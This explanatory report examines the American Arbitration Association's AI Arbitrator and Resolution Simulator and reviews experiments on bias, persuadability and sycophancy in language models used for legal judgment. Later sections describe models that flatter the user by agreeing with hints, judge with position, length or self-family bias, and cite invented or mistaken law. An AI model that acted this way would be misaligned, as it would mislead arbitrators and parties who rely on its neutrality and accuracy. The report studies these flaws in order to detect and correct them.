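The AAA built the system from over 1,500 of its own past construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), and added examples that experts had labelled. QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey, worked with arbitrators to find out how they assess evidence and break down claims. It used what it learned to write prompts (written instructions to a language model) and build agents (programs that each use a model for part of the work).

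In its announcement, the AAA describes the system as "trained" on the awards, which could mean that it used them to adjust the model's internal parameters or to write prompts. Training usually means the first, and a model adjusted on past awards may pick up patterns that nobody intended or wrote down. Prompts leave the model unchanged, and an outside reviewer could read them, but the underlying general-purpose model still has its own tendencies. The AAA may well have done both. A party worried about bias would want to know, because the two methods call for different checks.

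The American Arbitration Association's February 2026 slides, *Practical Exposure to AI*, explain that the AAA tested the system against completed cases before launch. The benchmark was "human parity" rather than perfection, which is sensible because two good arbitrators can disagree. But matching past awards shows only that the system decides as arbitrators did, including when they were wrong. The test is also much less informative if the AAA used the same awards to build the system, and the slides do not specify whether it did.

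### Claimed savings and actual use

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that cases using its AI Arbitrator finish 20 to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated 13 October 2025, three weeks before launch, attributes these figures to "early testing". The main web page now attributes them to "early results", but the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced any awards as of March 2026. The figures are best read as projections until the AAA publishes results from completed cases.

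The cost figure is more believable than the time figure, because the AAA sets the price, while the time depends on how parties and arbitrators behave. If the saving refers to fees alone, a 35 to 45% discount implies that a comparable traditional case costs about $3,800 to $4,500. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports a conflicting AAA estimate of the time saved: cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50%. Under the rules, a case without a counterclaim in which everyone uses the full time would take 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the time for comments on the summaries. To finish in 30 days, the parties would have to file early, however fast the software is.

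Demand was slow at first. In the American Arbitration Association's December 2025 podcast *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, its chief operating officer, Frank Rossi, doubted that anybody wanted to have the first award. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) found in March that many lawyers who were excited about the tool were still reluctant to go first. Quinn Emanuel attributes the slow demand partly to the need for both sides to consent. This is an obstacle once a dispute has begun, since each side tends to distrust whatever the other proposes. The pool of cases was also small. Rossi put the number of the AAA's documents-only construction cases in the hundreds per year.

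By December 2026 the AAA had also opened the service to documents-only commercial disputes, so the refrigeration case would now be an eligible type of dispute. Neither the main web page nor the rules give the number of cases decided so far.

The AAA expects to use the AI Arbitrator for more kinds of disputes. Akin's *International Arbitration* describes the construction service as limited to low-value claims and reports plans for higher-value ones, while Bloomberg Government mentions consumer and employment disputes. The AAA's *The World’s Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions* reports 580,000 cases filed across all its services in 2025, so a successful system could spread quickly. Consent would be much more doubtful in consumer cases. Two building firms can each decide whether a $2,500 procedure suits them, but a consumer usually accepts a company's standard terms without reading the arbitration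 clause.

Other institutions have chosen to use AI for tasks further from the decision. CIETAC, in China, is planning drafting tools, and JAMS, an American competitor of the AAA, offers AI transcription of hearings.

### Disclosure and consent

The AI Arbitrator does best on disclosure, because the parties must agree before entering the procedure that AI will help to write the award. The rules are also explicit that the AI will "make a preliminary decision in the case".

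On its main web page, the AAA describes the AI as mainly "an analytical and summarizing tool", but in its slides it says the AI performs structured legal reasoning and drafts decisions. The slides describe the procedure more accurately, since the software does everything from summarising the file to drafting the reasons. A company that reads only the web page could underestimate the AI's role in the process it is agreeing to.

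The wording on the human's role has improved. Under the earlier version, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator Rules*, the parties consented to an arbitrator "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the AI's decision. The February text adds "revising as needed". The change is small, but an arbitrator asked only to validate a draft might assume it is right.

The best feature of the design is that the parties check the summaries. If a summary of the refrigeration case left out the technician's visit, the buyer could point this out and know that the arbitrator will receive the comment. Opposing parties are well placed to find slant because each has a strong reason to look for whatever hurts its case.

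Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, sees a further benefit in the system, which in effect gives each party a chance to confirm that it has understood them correctly. She cites research showing that people accept unfavourable outcomes more readily when they feel heard. No court has the time to do this for every litigant. But a party can feel understood by the software even when the human arbitrator has barely read the file. If the procedure makes losing parties more content whether or not the award is right, a low number of complaints would be weak evidence that the awards are good.

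The check also ends too early to catch some errors. Suppose the buyer corrects the summary, and the software's issue analysis then concludes that the e-mail of 9 March was no notice because it did not mention the spoiled stock. The buyer would first see this point in the award. The rules forbid both the AI and the arbitrator to consider any position, argument or evidence the parties did not submit, which should prevent this if the software follows the rule and the arbitrator notices when it doesn't. It would be safer to show both sides the list of issues and the proposed answers, and give them two days to comment. The AAA may worry that the losing side would treat the answers as an appealable decision and argue the whole case again.

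### Neutrality and past awards

Any imbalance in the awards that shaped the system could reappear in its drafts. Suppose general contractors won 70% of past payment disputes against subcontractors because they usually kept better site records. A system could learn to favor the party with better records, or simply to favor the contractor. In a test against completed cases, both rules would often give the same answer. Favoring the contractor would give the wrong answer only when a subcontractor had unusually good records, and that subcontractor has the most to gain from a neutral decision.

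The test the AAA describes in its slides could therefore miss the problem. A better check would switch the parties' roles and names while keeping the evidence the same. The AAA says on its *AI Arbitrator* video page on guardrails that it evaluates the system's performance to identify potential bias, but a party cannot judge that claim without seeing the method and results.

Past awards are also a selective sample, because they leave out disputes that settled, which often had an obvious answer. Construction awards may be a poor guide to the commercial cases the system now handles. A construction contract often has an elaborate procedure for giving notice of a claim, whereas a wholesaler's supply contract may contain a single sentence about "written notice". If the system applied patterns from construction awards, it might read that sentence too strictly and favour the refrigeration seller.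 It is unknown whether the system does this, but it would be easy enough to test.

The rules let the software choose the human arbitrator who will check its work, and the only criterion they set is membership of the roster. Nothing suggests that the AAA favours arbitrators who approve drafts, but a selection method that rewarded quick awards would gradually do so, because rewriting a draft takes longer than approving it. Random selection among qualified arbitrators without conflicts would remove this concern with very little effort.

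### How much the human arbitrator decides

Whether the arbitrator really decides the case depends on what they do between opening the file and signing. The rules do not require the arbitrator to read the exhibits or write down a provisional view, and they expressly allow the arbitrator to approve the draft unchanged. An AI Arbitrator case leaves much less time for this work than the 45 hours that helped the chairman in *P v Q*. Even if the whole $2,500 went to the arbitrator, it would pay for only five hours at an assumed $500 an hour, while reading the 600-page refrigeration file at two minutes a page would take 20 hours.

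This comparison is a little unfair to the AAA. Brauer (2026) points out in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* that a single arbitrator typically handled such small disputes for a fixed fee already. That arbitrator was also short of time and had to spend some of it sorting invoices. With a good summary, the arbitrator could spend the same five hours on the e-mail and the notice clause, or could trust the draft and spend only one hour on the case. Experiments suggest that a first draft can anchor the person who reviews it, so it may sway even an arbitrator who intends to judge independently.

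Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* points out that the safeguard works only if arbitrators examine the case material themselves, which uses up the time the tool is meant to save. The promised time savings are therefore a rough indication of how much checking the AAA expects. Cases could become 20 to 25% shorter even with careful review, since much of the reduction could come from shorter waits between steps. A 90% drop in the arbitrator's own hours would be more worrying.

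The AAA's rules, main web page and published answers to common questions do not include figures on how often, or how much, arbitrators change the drafts. Even with such figures, a low rate of changes could mean either that the drafts were good or that arbitrators checked them less carefully. Suppose the system drafts 200 awards and 20 of them reach the wrong result. Careful arbitrators who catch 18 of the 20 would reverse 9% of the drafts and leave two wrong awards. Hurried arbitrators who catch six would reverse only 3% and leave 14 wrong awards.

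The AAA's own monitoring has the same weakness, because its slides list human edits as a way to do ongoing review. A low edit rate could mean that the drafts are good or that arbitrators aren't reading them. To tell the difference, the AAA could have other arbitrators decide a sample of the files without seeing the drafts. It should also count changes to the outcome or the damages separately from changes to the wording.

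A losing party would find it hard to prove that the arbitrator had simply approved the draft. The draft presumably remains on the AAA's platform, so better evidence exists than in the case of the private chatbot. A party can request copies of case documents, but the AAA decides which are privileged or confidential, and the parties promise not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff as witnesses. In its answers to common questions, the AAA assures users that accountability stays with the human, who must find and correct any errors. Under the rules, however, neither the arbitrator nor the AAA is liable for any act or omission connected with the case, so this accountability means little more than having one's name on the award. American arbitrators would have broad immunity even without this rule.

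### The AAA's defence and its critics

McCormack's best argument is that many people and small firms give up on disputes because they cannot afford to have them decided. Without a $2,500 procedure, a subcontractor owed $15,000 might simply write off the debt, so even a decision that a human has reviewed only lightly could be a large improvement. The argument is much weaker for the higher-value claims that the AAA plans to add, because the parties to those can pay for an arbitrator to read the file.

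The AAA also argues that human deciders are opaque. Its *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration’s Future* presents McCormack's argument that people trust judges and arbitrators without seeing how they reached their conclusions, whereas a well-governed system can be audited. The argument has some merit, but an audit trail helps only those who can see it. In the present design, the AAA sees the drafts and edits, while the parties receive only the final award, as they would from any arbitrator.

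Quinn Emanuel reports that some critics object to the whole idea, arguing that weighing evidence and judging credibility require a human form of judgment that is hard to program. The AAA has largely avoided this objection so far by excluding live witnesses. But a case can turn on credibility even if nobody testifies, as in a dispute about whether somebody backdated an invoice, so Mayer Brown (2025) overstates the effect of the documents-only limit when it writes that the limit eliminates such cases. The arbitrator should send a case like this to a hearing. The rules don't expressly provide for one, though they let the AAA remove a case that does not fit.

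Arbitrators who have worked with the system have mostly described its development. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin recounts joining a group of construction lawyers who tested its outputs during 2025. The developers took up the group's feedback week after week, and the requirement of a human signature gave Pipkin further confidence. The account is plausible and reflects well on how the AAA worked. It is weak evidence about the awards, because it describes no errors the testers found and no decided cases. The AAA published it, and Pipkin is on the panel of arbitrators for these cases.

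Outside testing would be more convincing. In the December podcast, McCormack announced a white paper by John Choi, an academic at Washington University in St. Louis whom the AAA had allowed to test the system. The paper's value will depend on whether Choi was free to choose the cases and report failures.

Rossi also suggested in the podcast that some parties may eventually agree to accept the AI's decision with no human involved. That may be reasonable for a small debt between two willing companies, and it would at least be more honest than paying a person to approve drafts without reading them. However, countries that require a human arbitrator might not treat the result as an award.

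### The Resolution Simulator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) introduced a companion product, the Resolution Simulator, in 2026. According to the AAA's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, a single party submits its side of a dispute and receives a simulated, non-binding decision without a human arbitrator. The party can use the decision to plan a case or decide whether to settle.

Such a tool can save money by showing an overconfident claimant a weak point in its case before it files. But a simulation based on one side's papers will probably favor that side, since nobody has submitted the best argument against it. The refrigeration seller, for example, might leave out the technician's visit and get a very favorable result.

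The simulator also creates a problem for the AI Arbitrator. Quinn Emanuel reports that both products use the same analytical reasoning. Unless the AAA limits repeated use, a party could try ten versions of its brief in the simulator and file the one that does best. Lawyers have long tailored briefs to an arbitrator's known views, but they could not test drafts on that arbitrator first. A party with more money or patience would gain an advantage unrelated to the merits, and a human arbitrator who starts from the software's analysis might not notice it.

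### Surveys of arbitration users

Few arbitrations run on the AAA's system, so surveys are the main source on how ordinary tribunals use AI. The largest regular survey is the *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), produced by Queen Mary University of London with the law firm White & Case. It drew 2,402 completed questionnaires, nearly twice as many as the previous edition in 2021. Respondents included arbitrators, tribunal secretaries, in-house lawyers, outside counsel and academics. According to White & Case, the survey breaks down some results by role and region.

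Legal Futures' *Arbitration specialists split on faster procedures but see role for AI* reflects a general openness to AI. Knowing this is useful to an institution planning a new service, but it reveals little about what tribunals do. A lawyer who represents parties can report on their own firm's use of AI but can only guess at the arbitrator's. The answers of arbitrators and secretaries matter most here, and an average across all 2,402 respondents would hide them.

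The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) summarises a study of trust that the AAA and the legal research company Jus Mundi published in September 2026. Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI reported significantly greater trust in it than those who do not. This comparison cannot establish the title's claim that experience increases trust. If 50 of 100 arbitrators trust AI, and 40 of those 50 use it regularly but only 10 of the other 50 do, then 80% of users trust it and 20% of non-users do, even if using AI never changed anyone's mind. People who stopped using AI after finding that it had invented a case would widen the gap further.

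Both sponsors sell AI products to lawyers, which is a reason to examine the headline closely, though the finding is unsurprising. Higher trust among users is not necessarily good, because it could come from learning where a tool is reliable or from getting used to not checking its output.

### Undisclosed use

Surveys are worst at measuring whether arbitrators use AI to draft awards, the use that matters most for delegation, because arbitrators have reason to hide it. Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* describes a small survey of arbitrators in which 12 respondents (80%, which implies a total of 15) reported not using AI at all in their arbitration and mediation work. One used AI to summarise transcripts or long exhibits, and nobody was "prepared to admit" using it to draft awards. One arbitrator explained that the parties had bargained for the arbitrator's own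 reasons, "not for AI's".

The article's choice of verb suggests that its author suspected some respondents of holding back. Even if all 15 answered honestly, the sample is too small to show that drafting awards with AI is rare. If 18% of all arbitrators did it, a random sample of 15 would still contain none of them about one time in 20. Arbitrators who draft with AI without telling the parties are also the least likely to answer truthfully, or at all, because they would be admitting to a possible ground for annulment.

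Unofficial use of AI can be common in other workplaces. In the AAA's podcast, the host, Zach Abramowitz, cited a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey in which 33% of companies had bought an AI tool while 76% of employees used AI at work. Arbitrators may be more cautious than office workers, but many are sole practitioners with nobody to supervise what they install.

Survey researchers can ask questions like this using a method called randomised response. Each arbitrator tosses a coin in private, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so no single yes is incriminating. If 120 of 200 arbitrators answer yes, about 100 of those answers come from the coin, and the other 20 come from the roughly 100 arbitrators whose coins landed tails. This gives an estimate that 20% have used AI in the way the question describes. The method needs a larger sample than a direct question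 does, and respondents have to understand and trust it.

The wording would also have to be more specific. An arbitrator may not know that a legal database uses AI to rank its results, so some will wrongly answer no to "Do you use AI?" A yes is not very informative either, because an arbitrator who reads an AI summary and then opens every exhibit it cites and one who reads only the summary would both truthfully say they use AI to summarise documents. It would be better to ask whether, in their most recent case, they relied on an AI summary of any exhibit they never opened.

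## Experiments on language models: bias and consistency in legal reasoning

Researchers can find out by experiment what a model does with a case file, which a survey of arbitrators would not reveal. They change one detail of a case, leave the rest alone and see whether the answer changes. A neutral model's answer should change only if the detail matters to the case. Most published experiments use court cases or general questions, so applying their results to arbitration takes some care.

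### One appeal decided by judges, students and GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments by Spamann and Klöhn. The case comes from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding and abetting war crimes, and the question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

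The experiment varied the precedent and the description of the defendant. Some participants received a precedent that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, and others received one that did, which supported reversal. Some read about a remorseful defendant who later worked for reconciliation, and others about one who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and effects that Posner and Saran report.

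| Version of the case | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction, sympathetic defendant | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Precedent supports conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Precedent supports reversal, sympathetic defendant | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Precedent supports reversal, unsympathetic defendant | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. A precedent for reversal lowered GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions by 22 percentage points, while the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges' figures are rough, since there were fewer than eight judges per version on average.

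GPT-4o still followed precedent only weakly. It upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when the precedent pointed to reversal, and the students responded to the precedent more strongly. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming. An arbitration has no lower court's judgment to affirm, but a model that favours whatever decision is already in the file could also favour a tribunal's earlier ruling.

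GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, while the judges could open the full texts. The trial judgment ran to about 164,000 words, more than the model could take in at once. An arbitrator who asks a tool for its view of a long file may likewise get an answer based on the tool's own summaries.

The judges' written reasons would not have revealed their bias, because none of them mentioned sympathy, although it evidently influenced them. GPT-4o's reasons looked more legal, citing precedent in 99% of its decisions, compared with 61% of the judges'. Three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose. GPT-4o never made this mistake, though the judges had only an hour.

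Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like the judges by telling it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It still treated the two defendants alike, but it stopped responding to the precedent. An instruction can therefore change a model's answers without having the effect the user wanted. An arbitrator who tells a tool to "give weight to commercial fairness" might get a different answer for reasons unrelated to fairness. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it forecast 17 or 18 votes to affirm in every version, which is a reason for caution about using a chatbot to predict a tribunal's decision.

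GPT-4o is an old model, but a check with many other models largely confirmed the result. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes *Silicon Formalism*, a paper by the same two researchers in which GPT-5 and 61 US federal judges decided a dispute about a car accident. The researchers varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the law was a fixed rule or a more flexible standard. GPT-5 was right every time. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes a similar result for questions about which jurisdiction's law applies. The models made no mistakes, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

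Arbitrators often have to decide which law governs a contract, so this is encouraging for a tool that checks their reasoning. It is weaker evidence about questions on which good lawyers disagree, because an experiment can score answers as right or wrong only when the right answer is already settled.

### Rigid rules and discretion

Ignoring sympathy looks neutral in the war crimes appeal, because the defendant's later remorse had little or nothing to do with whether he had aided the crimes. But the law sometimes requires the decision-maker to judge what is fair or reasonable. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) summarises a paper on cases that rules alone cannot settle, including those that lawmakers did not foresee and those where the standard is too vague to show whether the agreed facts meet it.

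The refrigeration dispute could become such a case. Suppose the governing law allows a seller to rely on a notice clause only if doing so is consistent with good faith. This seller received an e-mail about the fault and sent a technician two days later. A model that reads notice clauses strictly would ignore the visit and find for the seller, which would be an error because the law requires the decider to consider good faith. The model would treat Korean and Brazilian buyers alike, but it would favour sellers over buyers in case after case, because sellers tend to write the short deadlines.

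Strictness is not always a bias. Many companies want a tribunal to enforce the deadline they signed, and Article 28 of the Model Law lets arbitrators decide on fairness alone only if the parties expressly authorise it. The experiment with GPT-4o does not show how a model would handle good faith, because it presented the model with a consideration that the law treats as irrelevant. Posner points out in the lecture that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asks whether anyone would want them as judges. That is a fair question about judges, but an arbitrator with good judgment might welcome an assistant who knows the rules and applies them literally, as long as the arbitrator knows the assistant works this way.

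Models also differ in how they fill the gaps that rules leave. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 answers from five models to a classic question of contract theory, whether a party should break a contract when a more profitable deal comes along and it can fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 advised breach every time, a Gemini Pro model did so in 71.3% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9%. All of them correctly calculated the point at which breach became profitable, about $2,001, so arithmetic does not explain the gap.

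GPT-5 was completely consistent in this experiment and Claude Opus 4.1 nearly so, but they gave opposite advice. The models were advising a client, not deciding who should win, and a model that gives cautious advice may still award the right damages. But a model's general attitude to contracts could similarly affect its answer to a question about good faith. Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, suggests that parties could agree in advance on a "model of record". That would make the advice more predictable, but a party that knew the models' tendencies could bargain for the model that suited it.

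Judges and juries constantly decide what a "reasonable person" would have done. *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (Duke Today, 2026) reports that Duke University researchers found chatbots close to human judgments in some areas, with worrying tendencies in others. Posner prefers that a person decide close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This reason is weaker in arbitration, where the losing side usually can't appeal. A better reason to leave close calls to the arbitrator is that the parties chose that particular person to make them.

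### Names and roles

*Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a parent's gender changes a model's advice on sharing the care of children after a divorce. Czech law is formally gender-neutral on this. The researchers used four fairly small or older models: Meta's Llama 3.3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In each version of the case, one parent had a problem such as heavy drinking, secret debts or violence. The researchers called the parents either Adam and Eve or Parent1 and Parent2. They ran each combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers out of 2,880.

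On average, all four models gave the parent with the problem more time with the children when that parent was Eve than when it was Adam. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average share was 49% for Eve and 31% for Adam. The gap in the other models was three to eight percentage points.

Eve had also taken parental leave and earned less than Adam, so a gap between them does not prove that the names caused it. In the version without names, Parent2 had the same history as Eve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Parent2 35% and Parent1 32%, so most of its gap between Eve and Adam seems to come from the names. In Llama 3.3 the gap was about three points with or without names, which suggests that the names had no effect.

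Some of the largest differences need more cautious interpretation. When one parent moved the children to Prague without the other's consent, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Eve 70% and Adam 29%. When the parents were unnamed, it gave Parent2 65% and Parent1 34%, so the names explain only a small part of the gap. When one parent was violent towards the other, it gave Eve 68% and Adam 27%, but gave each unnamed parent about 30%.

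This last result looks like strong bias, but it could also be a recording error. If the model had reported the other parent's share, Eve's real share would be 32%, almost the same as Parent2's. GPT-5 nano's published average and spread imply that in one run it gave a mother who repeatedly hurt her children 100% of the time with them, which also looks more like a swapped label than a judgment. The researchers generally did not keep the models' full answers, so readers cannot check for such errors. They call the findings preliminary, ran no significance tests, and plan to test more models.

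The finding most applicable to commercial arbitration is that models differ, so finding no bias in one product is not evidence that another is unbiased. Companies have no gender, though their witnesses do, and a model could have similar associations with a company's nationality or state ownership. The study also never gave Adam's history to Eve, whereas a full party-swap test would exchange every detail that should not affect the outcome.

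### The language of the question

International disputes often involve two or three languages, and the best recent experiment on the effect of language comes from politics. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 political topics in response to prompts in 16 languages. For each combination of model, topic and language, they collected passages that argued for a position, argued against it, or stayed neutral. They then measured where the neutral passages fell between the model's own arguments for and against, so they did not have to decide where the political centre lies.

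The neutral point varied with the language. Factors related to language explained 62% of the systematic variation, while factors related to the choice of model explained 12%. All 11 models showed a similar pattern, so switching models would probably not remove the language effect. A developer could not correct it by adding a fixed amount for each language either, because the direction of the shift depended on the topic. The same language might shift the neutral point one way on democracy and the other way on immigration.

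However, the systematic variation was only 12% of the total, so language accounted for about 7% of all the variation (62% of 12%). The other 88% came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language, and this share did not shrink when the researchers set the models to produce their most likely output. Wording therefore mattered far more than language, although the 88% figure probably overstates the effect of rephrasing alone, because some prompts asked about a different aspect of the topic or for a different kind of text.

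These results carry over to arbitration only in part. Suppose a Korean seller and a Brazilian buyer arbitrate in English. The experiment changed the language of the prompt, so it is relevant to an arbitrator who could question the model in Korean, Portuguese or English. It did not test whether a model gives less weight to a witness statement because it is in Korean, which would matter more to the seller. A notice clause also leaves less room for a shift in tone than an article on immigration does. Still, asking an important question in both parties' languages and comparing the answers takes a few minutes, and a difference would be a good reason to go back to the documents.

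Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, note that models appear to know US law better than the law of other English-speaking countries, presumably because their training data contains more of it. A tool that performs well on New York law might do worse on Irish law, even when every document is in English.

### Order, length and wording

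A claimant's brief normally comes first in the file. This could matter because models that compare two texts can have a position bias, favouring the first or the second whatever it contains. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes two further biases of models that choose between answers, one towards the longer answer and one towards text written by a model of the same family.

All three could affect an arbitration. A party with a large legal team can file a longer brief. A party that drafts its brief with the same AI model the tribunal uses might benefit from the model's bias toward its own style. These biases have mostly been shown in chatbot answers to everyday questions, and they may not be equally strong for 80-page briefs. Harašta and colleagues cite research suggesting that the order and quantity of evidence can also bias a model's view of a case.

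The wording of instructions is harder to control than the order of briefs, because two briefs can be ordered in only two ways but a question can be phrased in countless ways. In the contract experiment that Rizner describes, telling a model to act as the client's lawyer raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of advising breach by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0 and left GPT-5's unchanged. Much like people, the models were also more likely to advise breach when the contract fixed a sum payable for it, by 8.9 percentage points on average.

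A short phrase about the model's role can matter as much as a term of the contract. Suppliers of legal tools usually write such phrases into instructions that the arbitrator never sees. An arbitrator who compares two products may in effect be comparing their hidden instructions, and a supplier can change a product's leanings overnight by editing those instructions, without changing the model.

### Balanced answers and forced choices

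A chatbot that gives a balanced answer to an open question may take sides when asked to judge. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three open models) on about 900 divisive questions, such as moral dilemmas and political controversies. Each model answered the questions directly, judged prepared answers for and against, and judged a debate between two copies of itself. The models could choose a neutral option every time.

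The models were most neutral when they answered directly. When they compared two opposing answers side by side, neutrality fell in every model and on every set of questions. When they scored each answer without seeing the other, the results were mixed. The models often gave two well-written answers equal marks, apparently because they were grading the quality of the reasoning. Without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side.

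A tool can take a side without being biased. An arbitrator has to decide, and when the evidence is evenly balanced the burden of proof settles the matter, so a tool that called every dispute a draw would be useless. The finding matters more for how an arbitrator uses a tool's open answers. If a chatbot writes an even-handed note on the e-mail of 9 March, the arbitrator may conclude that it is neutral and then trust its answer to "Which side has the better argument?", even though the note is poor evidence that this answer is neutral.

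The models in this experiment are old and the questions were not legal. Amayuelas and colleagues later tested whether newer models help both sides of a political question equally. An AI grader found an imbalance in 14.5% of pairs. The imbalances were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and ran in the same direction in all 11 models. This measure is closer to what arbitration needs, because a tool can help both sides equally and still conclude that one of them is right.

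### Persuasion and sycophancy

A good decision-maker has to be open to persuasion, but not so open that the better advocate always wins. Suttle and Lillis designed an experiment to measure where language models fall between ignoring advocacy and always siding with the better advocate. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. AI advocates of varying skill wrote arguments for each side, and other models judged them. If a model changes its decision when a stronger advocate takes over one side, with the facts and law unchanged, the advocate's skill has affected the outcome. The researchers also swapped the order of the arguments and looked separately at their legal content and style.

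Their setting is unusually close to arbitration because two opponents address one decider. In most earlier research, a single persuader talked to a model. Those studies found that larger models and those that reason step by step are harder to persuade, and that models give way more easily on subjective questions than on factual ones. An arbitration tool therefore seems easier to sway on questions of judgment, such as whether an e-mail was clear enough to count as notice, than on questions of fact, such as when the e-mail arrived.

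Sycophancy differs from persuasion by the parties because the influence comes from the user. An arbitrator who types "the notice looks late to me" has given the tool an opinion but no argument. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with, so a model can learn to agree. It could well reject a weak argument from the seller's lawyers but accept the same argument from the arbitrator, so a low score for persuadability by the parties does not show that a model is free of sycophancy.

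The war crimes experiment provides a little counterevidence. GPT-4o did not follow the researchers' sympathy instruction and often explained why the defendant's later conduct was irrelevant. But the researchers had told it how to decide without saying which result they hoped for, which an arbitrator's hint usually reveals.

### Invented and mistaken law

Posner and Saran cite a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which models hallucinated in 58% to 88% of legal tasks. The study tested old general-purpose models, so its figures are a poor guide to current products. Legal research tools usually search a database before they answer, which should make invented cases rarer. They can still cite a real case for a point the court did not decide, and this error is harder to catch because the case exists.

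More recent studies have focused on the quality of whole answers. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. According to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*, they also flagged the AI's answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues'.

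This is strong evidence that models can explain contract law well. It does not measure how often they invent citations. Contract law for students is also among the best-documented subjects a model could be asked about, and much less has been written about the issues in a dispute over a rarely litigated clause under a small country's law.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a harder test, in which models took the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears appeals about public contracts. GPT-4.1 was more than 97% accurate at extracting formal information such as dates and parties, but the models averaged below 40% on substantive legal analysis. The gap supports the common view that an arbitrator can trust a tool more with a chronology than with a legal conclusion. A later model might have narrowed the gap, but newer models do not always do better on legal exams. ABA Journal's *Is AI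 getting better at law school exams?* reports that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform OpenAI's year-old o3 on a set of law school finals, where o3 had already earned grades from B to A+.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long award. If one citation in 100 is false and the errors are independent, an award with 40 citations has about a 33% chance of containing at least one. The work of a tool advertised as having "99% accuracy" per citation therefore still needs a full check.

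### Correcting a biased model

The simplest correction for position bias is to run the comparison twice, with the briefs in both orders, and average the results. An arbitrator could do this with little effort and no technical help. But it doesn't correct a preference for longer briefs, because changing the order doesn't change their length.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, a paper from October 2026, offers a more general method called CaLLM, which leaves the model unchanged and corrects its confidence afterwards. Suppose a model compares pairs of answers and is 80% confident, on average, that the longer one is better. If people preferred the longer answer in only 65% of those pairs, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points in that group.

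CaLLM works in the following steps:

1. The model compares many pairs of answers for which human preferences are already known, and reports its confidence in each choice.
2. Another program turns each pair into a list of numbers that captures how the two answers differ.
3. The correction program looks for groups of pairs in which the model's confidence is systematically too high or too low, at each level of confidence.
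4. It adjusts the confidence in those groups until the average error is close to zero. If the adjustment takes the confidence below 50%, the choice changes.

The third step is the useful part because it can find biases that nobody has named. The paper proves that this works only if the numbers from the second step contain enough information to reveal the pattern of errors. If the developers already suspect a bias, they can label it directly instead of relying on the program to find it.

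The researchers tested CaLLM on five collections of paired answers. It cut the median error linked to position by about 64%, to length by 60% and to model family by 46%, compared with at most 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively, for the other methods they tried. Accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Labelling the biases reduced the errors further, especially for length.

None of the five collections concerned law. CaLLM most needs human choices to learn from, and arbitration lacks the hundreds or thousands it used. An arbitral institution could use past awards instead, but if those awards favoured one side, CaLLM would treat a neutral model as biased and shift it toward that side. The guarantees are also weakest for rare groups, such as cases with exhibits in Korean, because there are few past decisions to learn from.

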